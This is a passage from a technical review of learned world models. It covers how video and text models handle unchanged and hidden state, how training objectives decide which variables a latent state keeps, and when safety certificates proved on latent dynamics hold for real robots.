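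Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their own model on 1.5 million such clips. It solved the turntable task and beat the three other models that continue a clip directly from its last frame. Of all 14 models, it ranked first when a screen passed in front of motionless objects but eighth when objects collided, so training helped it more with keeping things unchanged than with predicting how they should change.

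The evidence is limited because the test clips came from the same 150 generators as the training clips, and the models differ in design as well as training. The raters also weighed natural motion and fidelity to the text, so the ranking does not measure persistence alone. A verifier can't use it to estimate how often an object will be in the wrong place.

### When the camera looks away

*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) tests directly for freezing. Each of its 225 tasks starts a process, such as water filling a glass or a mattress deflating, and then hides it. Depending on the model, an object blocks the view, the lights go out, or the camera turns away and back. If the process has not advanced when it reappears, the model has frozen it.

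For Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro combined, the process advanced in 84.6% of tasks when it stayed in view and in 17.4% when something hid it. The models could evidently generate the change, but they usually did so only when it was visible. No model completed 10% of the hidden tasks with correct progress, physics and coherence.

Models with a controllable camera did even worse. HY-WorldPlay produced coherent scenes in 88.2% of the tasks Ma and colleagues could score, but the hidden process advanced in none of them. It would have scored very well on a test that covered only whether objects vanish or change shape.

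Ma and colleagues examined one model with added memory, VMem, and found that the memory did not help. VMem recalled the first frame accurately but brought it back unchanged. They suspect that this is partly due to the training data, because the videos with the most camera movement are often renderings of static scenes.

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, ran a larger test called WRBench, with 9,600 videos from 23 models. In one example a cat is about to jump onto a bed, the camera turns away, and the cat should be on the bed when the camera returns. A wrong ending could have several causes, so the scoring has six parts:

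1. For models that accept a camera path, did the camera follow it?
2. For models that accept only text, did the camera turn the way the text asked?
3. Is the picture intact, without cuts or objects that change identity?
4. While the cat is visible, are its position and action right?
5. Did the cat leave the view and come back clearly enough to judge?
6. If it did, is it in the right place and the right state?

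Only 2,073 of the videos reached the last step. Hailuo 2.3 had the best score for actions in view, but it hid the object and brought it back in just 6.3% of its videos, mostly because its camera hardly turned away. Gen3C, which stores a 3D record of the scene, did so in 73%, but its score for the object's state on return was only 0.64 out of 1. The typical failure was to resume the event where the camera had left it.

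There is no sign that a larger model of this kind solves the problem. The score for the returned state was 0.66 for the version of Wan-Fun 2.1 with 1.3 billion parameters and 0.62 for the version with 14 billion. This drop does not show that size makes things worse, because the two averages come from different sets of clips, probably fewer than 100 each, and the larger model brought the object back more often, perhaps in harder cases. The score is the average probability that an automatic judge assigned to the right answers, so 0.66 does not mean that 66% of the videos were correct.

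The kind of event mattered more. Models scored worse on returned objects that had changed in place, for example by folding or tipping over, than on those that had moved. Gen3C scored 0.56 on objects that had changed in place and 0.71 on objects that had moved. A stored 3D record contains the earlier positions of surfaces but no information about changes that happened out of view. HyDRA, whose memory is designed for objects that reappear, had the lowest score of all the models, 0.45. Lu and colleagues conclude that world models need a memory of what changed as well as where things were.

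*LiveWorld* (2026) updates the hidden parts of the scene separately from rendering the image, in order to keep track of what is out of view. It scored 0.60 on returned state in WRBench, so this separation alone was not enough to track hidden parts reliably.

Both benchmarks use a vision-language model as the judge. *World Observer* (2026) objects that such a judge rates whether an object's reappearance looks natural but cannot verify where the object went while hidden. The judges agree well with people. Lu and colleagues found that the judge and annotators preferred opposite videos in only 8 of 136 comparisons about returned state. But people can't see the hidden interval either. The objection matters little for checking whether the cat ended up on the bed, but it matters a great deal if a specification requires a robot to stay half a metre away from the cat throughout.

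These benchmarks also use generated images rather than latent states, so they cannot show whether an error comes from the encoder, the dynamics or the decoder. For a verifier, they are mainly a warning that video models often predict that nothing changed while the camera was away, even when something did.

### Counting changed and unchanged facts in text

Text makes the two errors easier to separate, because the state can be an explicit list of facts. Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, gave GPT-4 the complete state of a text game and an action, and asked for the next state. They scored steps in which nothing should change separately from steps in which something should. GPT-4 either wrote out the full state or listed only the differences. With rules written by people, its accuracy was as follows:

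| What GPT-4 predicted | Nothing should change | Something should change |
|---|---|---|
| Whole step, full state | 63.5% | 59.9% |
| Whole step, differences only | 73.9% | 51.6% |
| Environment's own changes, full state | 73.8% | 38.6% |
| Environment's own changes, differences only | 92.3% | 22.2% |

Listing only the differences, the shortcut STRIPS took, reduced one error here but increased the other. The effect was strongest for changes the environment makes by itself, such as a cup filling after someone turns on the tap above it. A single average error would have hidden most of this.

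Even so, the test scores each step as a whole, so it does not measure whether each fact persists. If the cup should fill and GPT-4 also changes the unrelated stove, the step counts as one error in the "something should change" column. A verifier would need a record of which fact was wrong.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and later work reports much higher accuracy. In *From Word to World* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted 56.8% of next states correctly in a simulated science laboratory, and 73.1% after seeing three examples. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports about 99% accuracy for single steps in this and another structured environment when models predict the full next state. If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has about a 37% chance of getting a hundred steps right.

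These newer figures are hard to interpret because they do not separate changed facts from unchanged ones. Most facts stay the same in any one step, so a model can score well just by copying the previous state. *MemWM* (2026) proposes a more selective measure of whether a predicted state preserves the facts that matter for the agent's behaviour.

In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) had language models update a written state one action at a time and restate every object after each action. For GPT-4o, this raised accuracy on questions about the full state from 74% to 95% in a setting with crates and trucks, but lowered it from 80% to 53% in another setting, Visitall. Language models, too, can alter facts that an action should leave unchanged or miss changes that it should cause, and Wu and Liu relate the errors to both the frame problem and the ramification problem, which is how to account for an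 action's indirect effects.

*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts changes without restating the facts that stay the same. The model first summarises the history as a written state. Given a sequence of up to ten or twenty future actions, it then writes a short list of insertions, updates and deletions for each action in one pass. Ordinary code applies these edits and copies everything else forward. The model never receives its own predicted states as input, so it avoids the usual way that errors build up over a long forecast.

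One of the three test environments is CEO-Bench, a simulated company. Copying the last known values scored 90.1 out of 100 one step ahead, against 93.8 for the new model, so a good one-step score on CEO-Bench is weak evidence that a model can predict change. Ten steps ahead, copying scored 59.2 and the new model 81.7. The strongest model that worked directly from the history, without a written state, scored 74.8. In Jericho, a set of text adventure games, ordinary step-by-step prediction from the history was better up to five steps ahead, and the new method was better from ten steps on.

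They also tested whether predictions depend on the actions in the right way. From the same company history, they created three futures, including one with aggressive growth and one with cost cutting. They then measured how much closer each prediction came to the outcome of its own action sequence than to the other outcomes, and subtracted the result of a forecaster that had no access to the actions. The new model had a small positive score of 0.024, while the two models that worked directly from the history scored below zero. This matters for verification because a model that forecasts nearly the same future for two plans is of little use for comparing them.

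This design is useful to a verifier because every fact that no edit mentions stays exactly the same. Anyone can read the edits and check the code that applies them. But the language model still generates the list of edits, and if it omits one, a fact that should have changed stays the same, just as it does in STRIPS when an action is missing an effect.

Another of their experiments suggests that the model's predictions may not depend only on the written state. They inserted a false fact into the state, a loss of $5,000 a week. This lowered accuracy over ten steps by an average of 11.1 points in a model that fed each predicted state back in, but by only 1.7 points in the new model. The new model was more robust to the error, but this also means that its predictions largely ignored a line in the state. A proof that relied on that line would apply to the text, but not necessarily to the model's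 later predictions.

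## How training decides which variables are represented

Whether a latent state represents the alarm at all depends on how engineers trained the model. The abstraction boundary separates the distinctions a model represents from those it leaves out. The designer of a hand-written model sets this boundary by choosing variables, whereas in a learned model the loss function and the training data together determine it. Training pushes the model to keep a distinction only if losing it would raise the loss on the recordings. A large encoder may keep more than that, but a verifier can't assume that it does.

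### Reconstructing the image

The oldest approach trains a decoder to rebuild the image from the latent state and penalises the difference at each pixel. The latent state then has to hold whatever accounts for most of the variation between images, which may have little to do with what matters. In a 64 × 64 image, a four-pixel warning light covers about 0.1% of the area. If the light is on in 5% of the recordings, a decoder that always draws it as off gets about 0.005% of all pixels wrong.

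Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, show the effect in a synthetic test. Each observation had 102 numbers. Two formed a signal whose movement was fully determined by the action, and the other 100 were fresh random noise at every step. An encoder trained only for reconstruction recovered the signal only when the latent state was nearly as large as the observation. All the numbers varied equally, so reconstructing the two signal numbers reduced the loss no more than reconstructing any other two. A second encoder was trained only to make the next latent state identifiable from the current one and the action. With 100 latent numbers, its error on the signal was about a hundred times lower than the reconstruction encoder's, but it lost nearly all the noise. Training on both objectives preserved both the signal and the noise.

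On real robot videos, giving more weight to predictability reduced the share of latent variation left unexplained by a linear predictor, from 21% to 7%, but raised the reconstruction error by 54%. Scardecchia and Yang reduced this trade-off by also giving the decoder a past frame. The decoder can then take unchanging details from that frame, so the latent state needs to carry only what changes.

This resembles the STRIPS shortcut. During a forecast, the past frame is the first frame, so whatever the latent state does not update tends to keep its original appearance. The design is efficient, but it moves many persistent facts out of the latent state, which a specification's readout would take as its input.

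### Predicting the next latent state

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), the family that includes V-JEPA 2, do without the decoder. In the simplest version, training adjusts the encoder E and the dynamics f to reduce the model error directly:

‖f(E(o), a) − E(o′)‖².

An encoder that maps every observation to the same vector brings the prediction error to zero but is useless. Engineers call this collapse and add a term to the training loss to prevent it. One such term, SIGReg, pushes the distribution of latent states towards a standard Gaussian, with equal spread in every direction. This forces the latent states to vary but doesn't specify what they must vary with.

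*Predictive Closure* (2026) argues that such encoders favour features whose next values are easy to predict. A fixed background adds nothing to the loss because its next value equals its current one, whereas a background that changes at random adds all of its unpredictability, so the encoder tends to drop it. This would explain why, in work by Karmann and colleagues, a JEPA trained on the video game Pong encoded the slowly changing score and suppressed the ball. In a model trained without reward in its loss, Pendharkar found that a randomly changing visual cue was barely decodable from the latent state, although the cue determined which action earned a reward.

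So this objective favours facts that hardly ever change, and it may lose facts about things that move or behave unpredictably, which are often the dangerous things. The bias also depends on the time step, since a feature that changes slowly from one frame to the next may change a great deal over a minute.

*AVL-JEPA* (2026) points out that latent states can selectively lose information about the dynamics, while most remedies for collapse rely on global statistics of those states, such as their variance or rank. The usual checks for collapse would therefore miss this loss. *MotionJEPA* (2026) tests for it by adding static distractors to the background of control tasks.

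### Losing the unstable directions

The clearest proof that a good prediction loss can hide a dangerous omission comes from control theory. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, study systems that run away without constant correction, such as a pole balanced on a cart. Near its balance point, such a system is approximately linear:

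x′ = Ax + Ba,

where x is the physical state and a is the action. Some directions v have the property that Av = λv, so that each step multiplies a deviation along v by λ. If |λ| is below 1, the deviation dies out by itself. If |λ| is 1 or more, it does not, and above 1 it grows. For brevity, "unstable" here covers both of the latter cases.

Suppose the latent state is z = Fx, leaving out a constant. Lemma 1 assumes that the actions are able to stabilise the system and that the observations reveal its state. A controller that receives only latent states can then stabilise the system if and only if there is no nonzero v with

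Av = λv, |λ| ≥ 1 and Fv = 0.

In other words, every unstable direction must remain visible through the encoder. Suppose two starting states differ by v, an unstable direction that is invisible. Their latent states are identical, so the controller takes the same action in both. After t steps they differ by λᵗv, which is still invisible and never shrinks to zero, so at least one of them fails to settle. Conversely, if every unstable direction is visible, a controller can estimate the physical state from the history of latent states and act on the estimate.

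Lemma 2 states that the standard loss can reach its minimum while the encoder drops every unstable direction. The proof splits the state into an unstable part x_u and a stable part x_s, in a system where the unstable part does not influence the stable one:

x_u′ = A_u x_u + Δx_s + B_u a

x_s′ = A_s x_s + B_s a

In block form, the matrix A has A_u and Δ in its top row and 0 and A_s in its bottom row. Now choose an encoder that ignores x_u and keeps only z = F_s x_s, where F_s is invertible. The next latent state is

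z′ = F_s A_s F_s⁻¹ z + F_s B_s a.

This contains only the current latent state and the action, so a linear predictor can predict it exactly, with zero prediction loss. If x_s has a Gaussian distribution in the training data, a suitable F_s rescales it to a standard Gaussian, which also minimizes the SIGReg term.

The model error here is zero for every state and action, but the pole could fall over even if a verifier correctly proves that the latent state settles at its target.

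The lemma shows only that such a solution exists, but ordinary data can make training likely to find it. In a small example, Toso and colleagues used one unstable direction with λ = 1.25, one stable direction with λ = 0.85, and a latent state of a single number. Starting deviations were typically 0.01 along the unstable direction and 0.3 along the stable one. They chose this imbalance because data from a policy that avoids accidents rarely contains large unstable deviations. An uncorrected deviation of 0.01 along the unstable direction grows to only about 0.03 in the five steps of a recording, but to about 8 in 30 steps. The trained model got the unstable direction substantially wrong, and its controller failed.

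### Recovering the action

Inverse dynamics training is another way to make the encoder keep information. A second network predicts each action from the latent states before and after it. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) uses this to keep enough information in the latent state to recover the agent's actions. In *No Gaussian Required* (2026), the network must pick the true action from those in the training batch, which is provably impossible if the encoder has collapsed.

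Toso and colleagues extend the task to a sequence, where the network must reconstruct all H actions from only the first and last latent states. For linear systems, they prove that if the actions in the data are varied enough and the reconstruction is exact, the encoder can't erase any direction that the actions can reach within H steps. If it did, two different action sequences could end in the same latent state, and no network could recover which one was taken. Under further assumptions, the directions in which actions cause the most variation converge on the unstable ones as H grows, because the system amplifies the effects of actions along them.

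Exact reconstruction is possible only if the H actions together contain no more numbers than the latent state or the physical state. In practice, the term therefore only encourages reconstruction, but it had a large effect. In a nonlinear cart-and-pole simulation, a controller computed from a linear approximation of the learned dynamics balanced the pole in none of ten trials after standard training and in all ten with action reconstruction. A simulated two-legged walker moved forward 9.15 metres on average when the planner used the new model, compared with 0.06 and 0.66 metres for two standard models and 14.43 metres for the true simulator.

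Even with standard training, however, two other planners balanced the pole in 90–100% of trials by repeatedly searching for good action sequences with the full nonlinear model. The linear controller's failure is therefore evidence of poor local dynamics near the balance point, not proof that the encoder had erased a direction. When the researchers froze a pretrained image encoder and trained only a small network on top of it, the result depended on the encoder. With iBOT, the best version with action reconstruction let the linear controller balance the pole in every trial, but with DINOv2, no version did. Action reconstruction can help the added network keep what the frozen encoder provides, but it can't recover what the encoder has discarded.

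For safety, the main limit is that the guarantee covers only directions the actions can reach. The robot cannot operate the alarm's switch, so its actions can be recovered from a latent state that omits the switch. The same applies to a pedestrian who ignores the robot.

An encoder can drop even an effect of the robot's own actions. Suppose opening the door always sets off the alarm, and the two always change together. The door alone is then enough to identify the action, and an encoder that keeps the door and drops the alarm still satisfies the theorem, because their joint change is a single reachable direction. A readout could infer the alarm from the door, but it would be wrong if something else set off the alarm.

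### Predicting reward and value

Another approach asks the model to be right only about what affects reward. The value of a policy in a given state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on, with each later step discounted by a factor γ. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, consider a set of policies and a set of functions v that assign a number to each state. Two models are value equivalent if, for all of these, they give the same result for

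E[r + γv(s′)],

the expected reward plus the discounted expectation of v in the next state. The models can disagree about the next state itself as long as this number comes out the same.

Adding policies and functions leaves fewer acceptable models, until only the true one remains. In the building with one door, the room, the door and the alarm give eight states, and the robot has three actions. Three independent policies and eight independent functions are enough to fix all the transition probabilities. If the robot earns rewards for deliveries, and the alarm affects neither the rewards nor the robot's movements, then any policy that ignores the alarm has the same value whether or not the alarm is ringing. At most four of these value functions can be independent, one for each combination of room and door, and they don't constrain what the model predicts about the alarm.

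*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version that requires only that the model give the right values. If the state consists of two parts, x and y, and the values depend only on x, the model can give y any dynamics without affecting planning. The alarm could ring at random in the model, or never, and the planner would still find the best delivery route. The paper also shows that, under mild assumptions, the training loss of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, is an upper bound on a loss that penalizes wrong values.

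Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and the same probability of reaching each group of bisimilar states. A bisimulation metric turns this into a distance between states by adding the difference in rewards to the discounted distance between the next states. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) trains an encoder so that distances between latent states match this metric. The aim is to discard everything irrelevant to control, which an encoder trained for reconstruction cannot do.

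Which distinctions a bisimulation metric preserves depends heavily on the reward. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) discusses tasks where the reward is mostly zero or constant. If every recorded reward is the same, all states count as bisimilar and can share one latent state. A reward that changes only when an accident happens is constant in recordings without accidents. In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the conventional metric also cannot represent certain distinctions because it defines the reward gap imprecisely.

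However, both ideas give engineers a direct way to change which variables the model represents. If the reward penalizes the alarm and the recordings include it ringing, states with the switch on and off are no longer bisimilar, because opening the door has different results in them. This requires someone to think of the alarm before training. Bisimulation can also provide formal error bounds.

### High reward from an unfaithful model

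Success at a task is weak evidence that a model has kept the right variables. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) calls a latent model faithful if it meets two conditions. In what follows, E(s) is the latent state that the encoder produces from real state s, and T(s, a) is the real next state after action a.

1. Predicting and encoding agree: f(E(s), a) = E(T(s, a)) for every state and action.
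2. Different real states always have different latent states.

The first condition means the model error is zero everywhere, and the second means every fiber contains only one state. The encoder in Lemma 2 meets only the first. The second condition is stricter than a single specification requires, since the model must represent even the colour of the walls. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider want a model that can serve any task.

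They measure the first condition with latent rollout consistency. The model forecasts latent states H steps ahead from a recorded sequence of actions, without seeing new observations. They compare the forecast with the latent states encoded from the real outcomes, and the score is the share of variation in those encoded states that the forecast explains. A faithful model scores 100% at every horizon. A collapsed model is also easy to predict, so they check the second condition separately by training probes (classifiers and regressors) to decode the physical state.

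They tested three families of model. DreamerV3 learns from reconstruction and reward, TD-MPC2 from reward and value without reconstruction, and LeWM from predicting latent states alone. The tasks were deliberately simple: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a cart (CartPole), and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm (Reacher). These are some of the CartPole results:

| Model and input | Consistency, 10 steps | Consistency, 30 steps | Reward |
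|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| LeWM, true state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| TD-MPC2, one image and true velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM, one image and true velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 earned almost the same reward even when its 30-step forecasts were nearly worthless, possibly because its policy and value networks make up for the poor dynamics model. LeWM has no such networks and plans directly with its model. But 30 steps cover only 0.6 seconds, so good forecasts over that period were not enough to plan a full swing-up.

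Across the three tasks, forecasts from images got worse faster than forecasts from the true state, and they sometimes did little better than a baseline that predicts no change.

The probes help explain why. Their errors for positions were mostly 0–7% of the error of a probe trained on shuffled data, while their errors for velocities were 3–22%. A single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so the encoder has to infer velocity from several images. Giving TD-MPC2 and LeWM the true velocities improved their forecasts substantially but did not help DreamerV3.

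Missing information was only part of the problem. In another test, the models received the true state after it had passed through an invertible nonlinear function, which loses no information. LeWM solved CartPole when the function had one layer but failed when it had two or three. So a variable can be fully present in the observations and still not be represented in usable form in the latent state.

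Good probe results don't guarantee high reward either. Adding noise to otherwise perfect dynamics lowered the reward, even though probes still decoded every variable perfectly. These results are counterexamples to the idea that success implies a faithful model, but they cover only small, deterministic tasks and three families of model, so they don't show that all latent models fail in this way.

### Merged and split states in sequence models

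Board games and street maps allow a more exact test, because researchers know which state each sequence of moves leads to. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests for two errors. A model makes a compression error if it allows different continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. It makes a distinction error if two sequences lead to different states and it misses the continuations that tell them apart.

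Checking only the next move can miss both. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A model that always gives every column the same probability has no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of states. The difference between two boards may not affect which moves are legal until many moves later, when a column fills up.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions from Manhattan taxi rides. Nearly all the predicted turns were legal, and a probe recovered the current intersection in over 90% of cases. But the model trained on shortest routes found only 20% of the continuations that distinguish one state from another. When each turn had a 1% chance of a deliberately difficult detour, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%, and when the chance was 10%, it fell to 6%.

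The training data strongly affected the results. A model trained on random walks through the city found nearly all the distinguishing continuations and coped with most detours, although it still often treated two routes to the same place as different states. In the board game Othello, a model trained on random games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games did badly. Competent behaviour leaves many states unvisited, as in the pole example, where the deviations were small. Recordings of a careful robot may therefore be poor training data for a model that has to predict what happens after a mistake.

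Vafa, Chang and colleagues later tested which distinctions a model uses when it learns something new (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025). They gave each Othello position a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the model on a few examples, and compared its predictions for other move sequences. If the model relies on the board, it should predict the same label for sequences that lead to the same board, and often different labels for sequences that lead to different boards.

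Pretraining on move prediction made all five types of network worse at separating different boards. The models were especially likely to treat two boards as the same when they had the same legal next moves. The training loss did not require the models to tell such boards apart, since a model can predict legal moves without keeping track of the rest of the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to output the full board, its boards were often wrong but still had the right set of legal moves.

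One response is to define the loss over the whole state. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) trains models to predict the complete state of a chess game after every move. This works for chess because everyone agrees on what the complete state is.

### Side effects that no training signal covers

A side effect is a change that the task did not call for, such as an alarm that rings during a delivery. If it brings no reward or penalty and does not interfere with the task, training on value does not push a model to represent it. A model trained on reconstruction will probably represent a side effect that covers much of the image, like a flooded floor, but could lose a small warning light.

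Suppose the owner writes the alarm specification a year after training. The engineers can test whether the latent state contains the switch setting by training a readout on equal numbers of recordings with the switch on and off. If even a flexible readout does no better than chance, the latent state probably does not contain the setting. The engineers then have to retrain the encoder with a loss that includes the switch, and any proofs about the old latent dynamics do not automatically apply to the new dynamics.

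Developers could try to prevent this by adding every possible side effect to the loss from the start. But they would need a list of everything an action might change, and the people who wrote models by hand could not complete such a list.

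## When a proof about the latent state holds in the world

No training method keeps every fact that a later specification might need, so a verifier has to work with an encoder that has discarded some information. Some losses are harmless, but others mean that a proof about the latent state may not hold in the world. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) works out how to tell which losses are harmless. A latent safety filter uses a learned latent state to decide whether to accept a robot's proposed action or replace it with a safer one. The paper extends a theorem from *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) about how much model error a proof about the latent state can tolerate.

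### What the verifier has to prove

Let x be the physical state, such as the positions and speeds of a robot and the things around it. The true safety function h(x) is negative for unsafe states and zero or more for safe ones. For a robot that must stay at least half a metre from a shelf, h could be the distance to the shelf in metres minus 0.5. The encoder E maps x to the latent state z = E(x), and the controller chooses its action u from z alone.

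The verifier cannot use h directly, because h depends on the physical state. It uses a function φ of the latent state instead. For Mootz and colleagues, φ is a certificate if

φ(E(x)) ≤ h(x) for every reachable state x.

A state is reachable if the system can get there from a permitted starting state under the controller in use. When φ is a certificate and φ(z) is at least zero, the physical state is safe.

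All the states in a fiber share one latent state, so they share one value of φ. That value can be no higher than the lowest h among the fiber's reachable states. If a fiber has three reachable states, with h equal to 0.9, 0.6 and −0.2, then φ can be at most −0.2, and the verifier has to treat all three as unsafe.

Lutkus and colleagues express this requirement as an induced safe set, which contains a latent state only if the encoder maps no unsafe physical state to it. One unsafe state in a fiber is enough to exclude the corresponding latent state, so the latent state in this example is outside the set.

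A certificate describes a single moment, so the verifier must also prove that φ stays at or above zero over time. Control engineers do this with barrier functions. As Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) recount in *Control Barrier Functions*, the idea goes back to a theorem from the 1940s: a system cannot leave a region if its motion never points outward at the boundary. The modern condition also applies inside the region:

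dφ/dt ≥ −αφ,

where α is a positive constant. With α = 2, φ may fall at a rate of at most 1 when it equals 0.5, and at most 0.2 when it equals 0.1. At zero it may not fall at all.

The verifier can check the barrier condition using the latent dynamics alone. The certificate condition also involves the physical state, and a function can satisfy the barrier condition but fail the certificate condition.

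### A failure with no model error

Mootz and colleagues prove this with a system of two variables. The encoder keeps x₁ and drops x₂, so z = x₁. With one choice of numbers, the system is

dx₁/dt = u

dx₂/dt = 0.5x₂

h = 1 − x₁ − x₂.

The hidden variable x₂ could be the excess heat in a battery that warms faster the hotter it gets. The controller always chooses u = 0, and x₁ starts at 0, so it stays there. If x₂ also starts at 0, nothing ever changes and h stays at 1. If x₂ starts at 0.01, it grows as 0.01e^(0.5t), where t is time, and h = 1 − 0.01e^(0.5t):

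| Time | Hidden variable x₂ | True safety h | Latent state z | Barrier 1 − z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 1 |
| 9.2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | 4.03 | −3.03 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 29.8 | −28.8 | 0 | 1 |

The system becomes unsafe when e^(0.5t) passes 100, after about 9.2 time units. The latent dynamics dz/dt = u are exact throughout, so the model error is zero. The function 1 − z satisfies the barrier condition for every α. A verifier could correctly prove that 1 − z stays at 1 forever, even as the physical state moves arbitrarily far into the unsafe region.

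Choosing a different φ would not help. The single number φ(0) must be no higher than h at every reachable state with x₁ = 0. Even −1,000 is too high, because h falls below that after about 23 time units. Every fiber contains unsafe states, so the induced safe set is empty and the theorem of Lutkus and colleagues does not apply.

The impossibility depends on letting the system run indefinitely. If it runs for 8 time units and x₂ starts no higher than 0.01, h stays above 0.45 and a certificate exists for that period. But the engineers must know the starting bound and the growth rate, and they cannot learn either from z. If x₂ started at 0.1, the system would become unsafe after 4.6 time units.

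### Why a monitor cannot notice

Engineers often add a runtime monitor, which watches the system and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. If the monitor receives only the latent states and the actions, it can't distinguish the safe run from the unsafe one, because it receives z = 0 and u = 0 at every moment in both. It therefore raises an alarm in both runs or in neither. A longer memory or a larger network wouldn't help, and neither would tracking the model error, which is zero in both runs. To distinguish the runs, the engineers have to change the encoder or give the monitor a sensor that bypasses it.

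Mootz and colleagues also construct this failure for a pole balanced on a cart whose track extends 2 metres either side of the centre. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and angular speed but drops the cart's position and speed. This does not make the latent model less accurate, because the pole moves the same way wherever the cart is.

They simulated two runs that started with the same pole angle and produced identical latent histories. In one, the cart started at rest in the centre and passed an end of the track after 9.0 seconds. In the other, it started 1.5 metres from the centre, moving outward at half a metre per second, and passed the opposite end after 1.8 seconds.

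### What happens when one condition is missing

Three things together cause the two-variable failure: the lost quantity does not appear in the latent state, it grows by itself, and it can lower h without limit.

Suppose x₂ slightly affects x₁, so that dx₁/dt = u + cx₂ for some small c. Anyone who can measure how fast z changes can then calculate x₂ = (dz/dt − u)/c, but dividing by c magnifies measurement errors. With c = 0.01, an error of 0.001 in the measured rate becomes an error of 0.1 in x₂. By the time h reaches zero, z is changing at only about 0.01 per time unit, so a monitor could in principle notice the problem but might do so too late.

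Now suppose that x₂ is invisible but decays instead of growing. In another of Mootz and colleagues' examples, x₁ stays at 0.5 and pushes x₂ up while x₂ decays at rate k:

dx₂/dt = x₁ − kx₂.

The safety function is h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂, and x₂ starts between −0.5 and 0.8. Over time x₂ settles at 0.5/k. With k = 0.8, h never falls below 0.1. With k = 0.5, it can fall to zero, and with k = 0.25, to −0.5. The latent barrier 1 − z is 0.5 in all three cases. Stability therefore bounds the possible harm but does not make the system safe.

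In the third case, x₂ is invisible and grows, but its effect on safety is limited. If h = 1 − x₁ − tanh(x₂), the last term can lower h by at most 1. Then φ(z) = −z is a certificate, and the system is safe whenever x₁ ≤ 0.

A certificate can exist and still be useless. In the building with the alarm, let h be 1 when the alarm is quiet and −1 when it rings. This h is bounded, so a certificate always exists. But if the encoder maps quiet and ringing states to the same latent state, φ has to be −1 at that latent state, and the verifier can never approve it.

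### The margin for model error

Learned latent dynamics are never exactly right. Let γ be the largest difference, over all the states the proof covers, between the true rate of change of z and the rate predicted by the latent dynamics f. This is a continuous-time version of the worst-case model error, and Lutkus and colleagues call this bound forward conjugacy. Let L be the steepest slope of φ, so that moving z by a small distance changes φ by at most L times that distance.

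The true rate of change of φ is the rate the model predicts plus the effect of the model error. The barrier condition keeps the predicted rate at or above −αφ, and the effect of the error is at least −Lγ. So

dφ/dt ≥ −αφ − Lγ.

The right-hand side is zero when φ = −Lγ/α, so φ cannot fall below that value if it starts at or above it. The model-error margin is therefore

σ = Lγ/α.

Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, had derived the same kind of margin for disturbances to a controller's actions.

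This margin does not grow with time, unlike the bound on drift in a stored fact. When φ is below zero, the barrier condition requires the predicted motion to increase φ, and to do so faster the further φ has fallen. With L = 1, γ = 0.1 and α = 2, the margin is 0.05 whether the system runs for a minute or a year.

Lutkus and colleagues tested the theorem in a simulation of two vehicles that had to stay at least 4.5 units apart. A hand-designed encoder reduced the six-number state to three numbers, the relative position and the heading of the controlled vehicle. An unmodelled disturbance of strength 1 constantly pushed the vehicles together. With L = 1 and α = 2, the margin was 0.5, so they set the barrier at a distance of 5 units. The controlled vehicle reached its goal and never came closer than 4.5 units to the other vehicle. Merging states did no harm because the distance depends only on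 the relative position, which the encoder keeps.

A learned encoder can have a much larger γ. In *From Points to Sets*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder to compress 16 numbers into 8 for a simulated quadrotor that carries a hanging load through a gate. The largest error over 547 recorded steps near the gate was 2.46, and the proof did not establish any of their three safety conditions.

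Their controller, which checked each barrier over every state within the assumed measurement error, still passed the gate safely in all five scenarios. A controller that checked only the estimated state did so in one. But a fiber differs from a range of measurement error, which better sensors can shrink, because its states remain merged no matter how precisely anyone measures them.

Lutkus and colleagues also define a backward error, which converts the predicted latent motion into physical motion and compares it with the true physical motion. In the two-variable failure, this error is 0.5x₂, so it reveals the hidden growth, but only to someone who can measure the physical state. It would miss a hidden quantity that never changes: if x₂ stayed at 2, both errors would be zero even though h would be −1.

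### The margin for merged states

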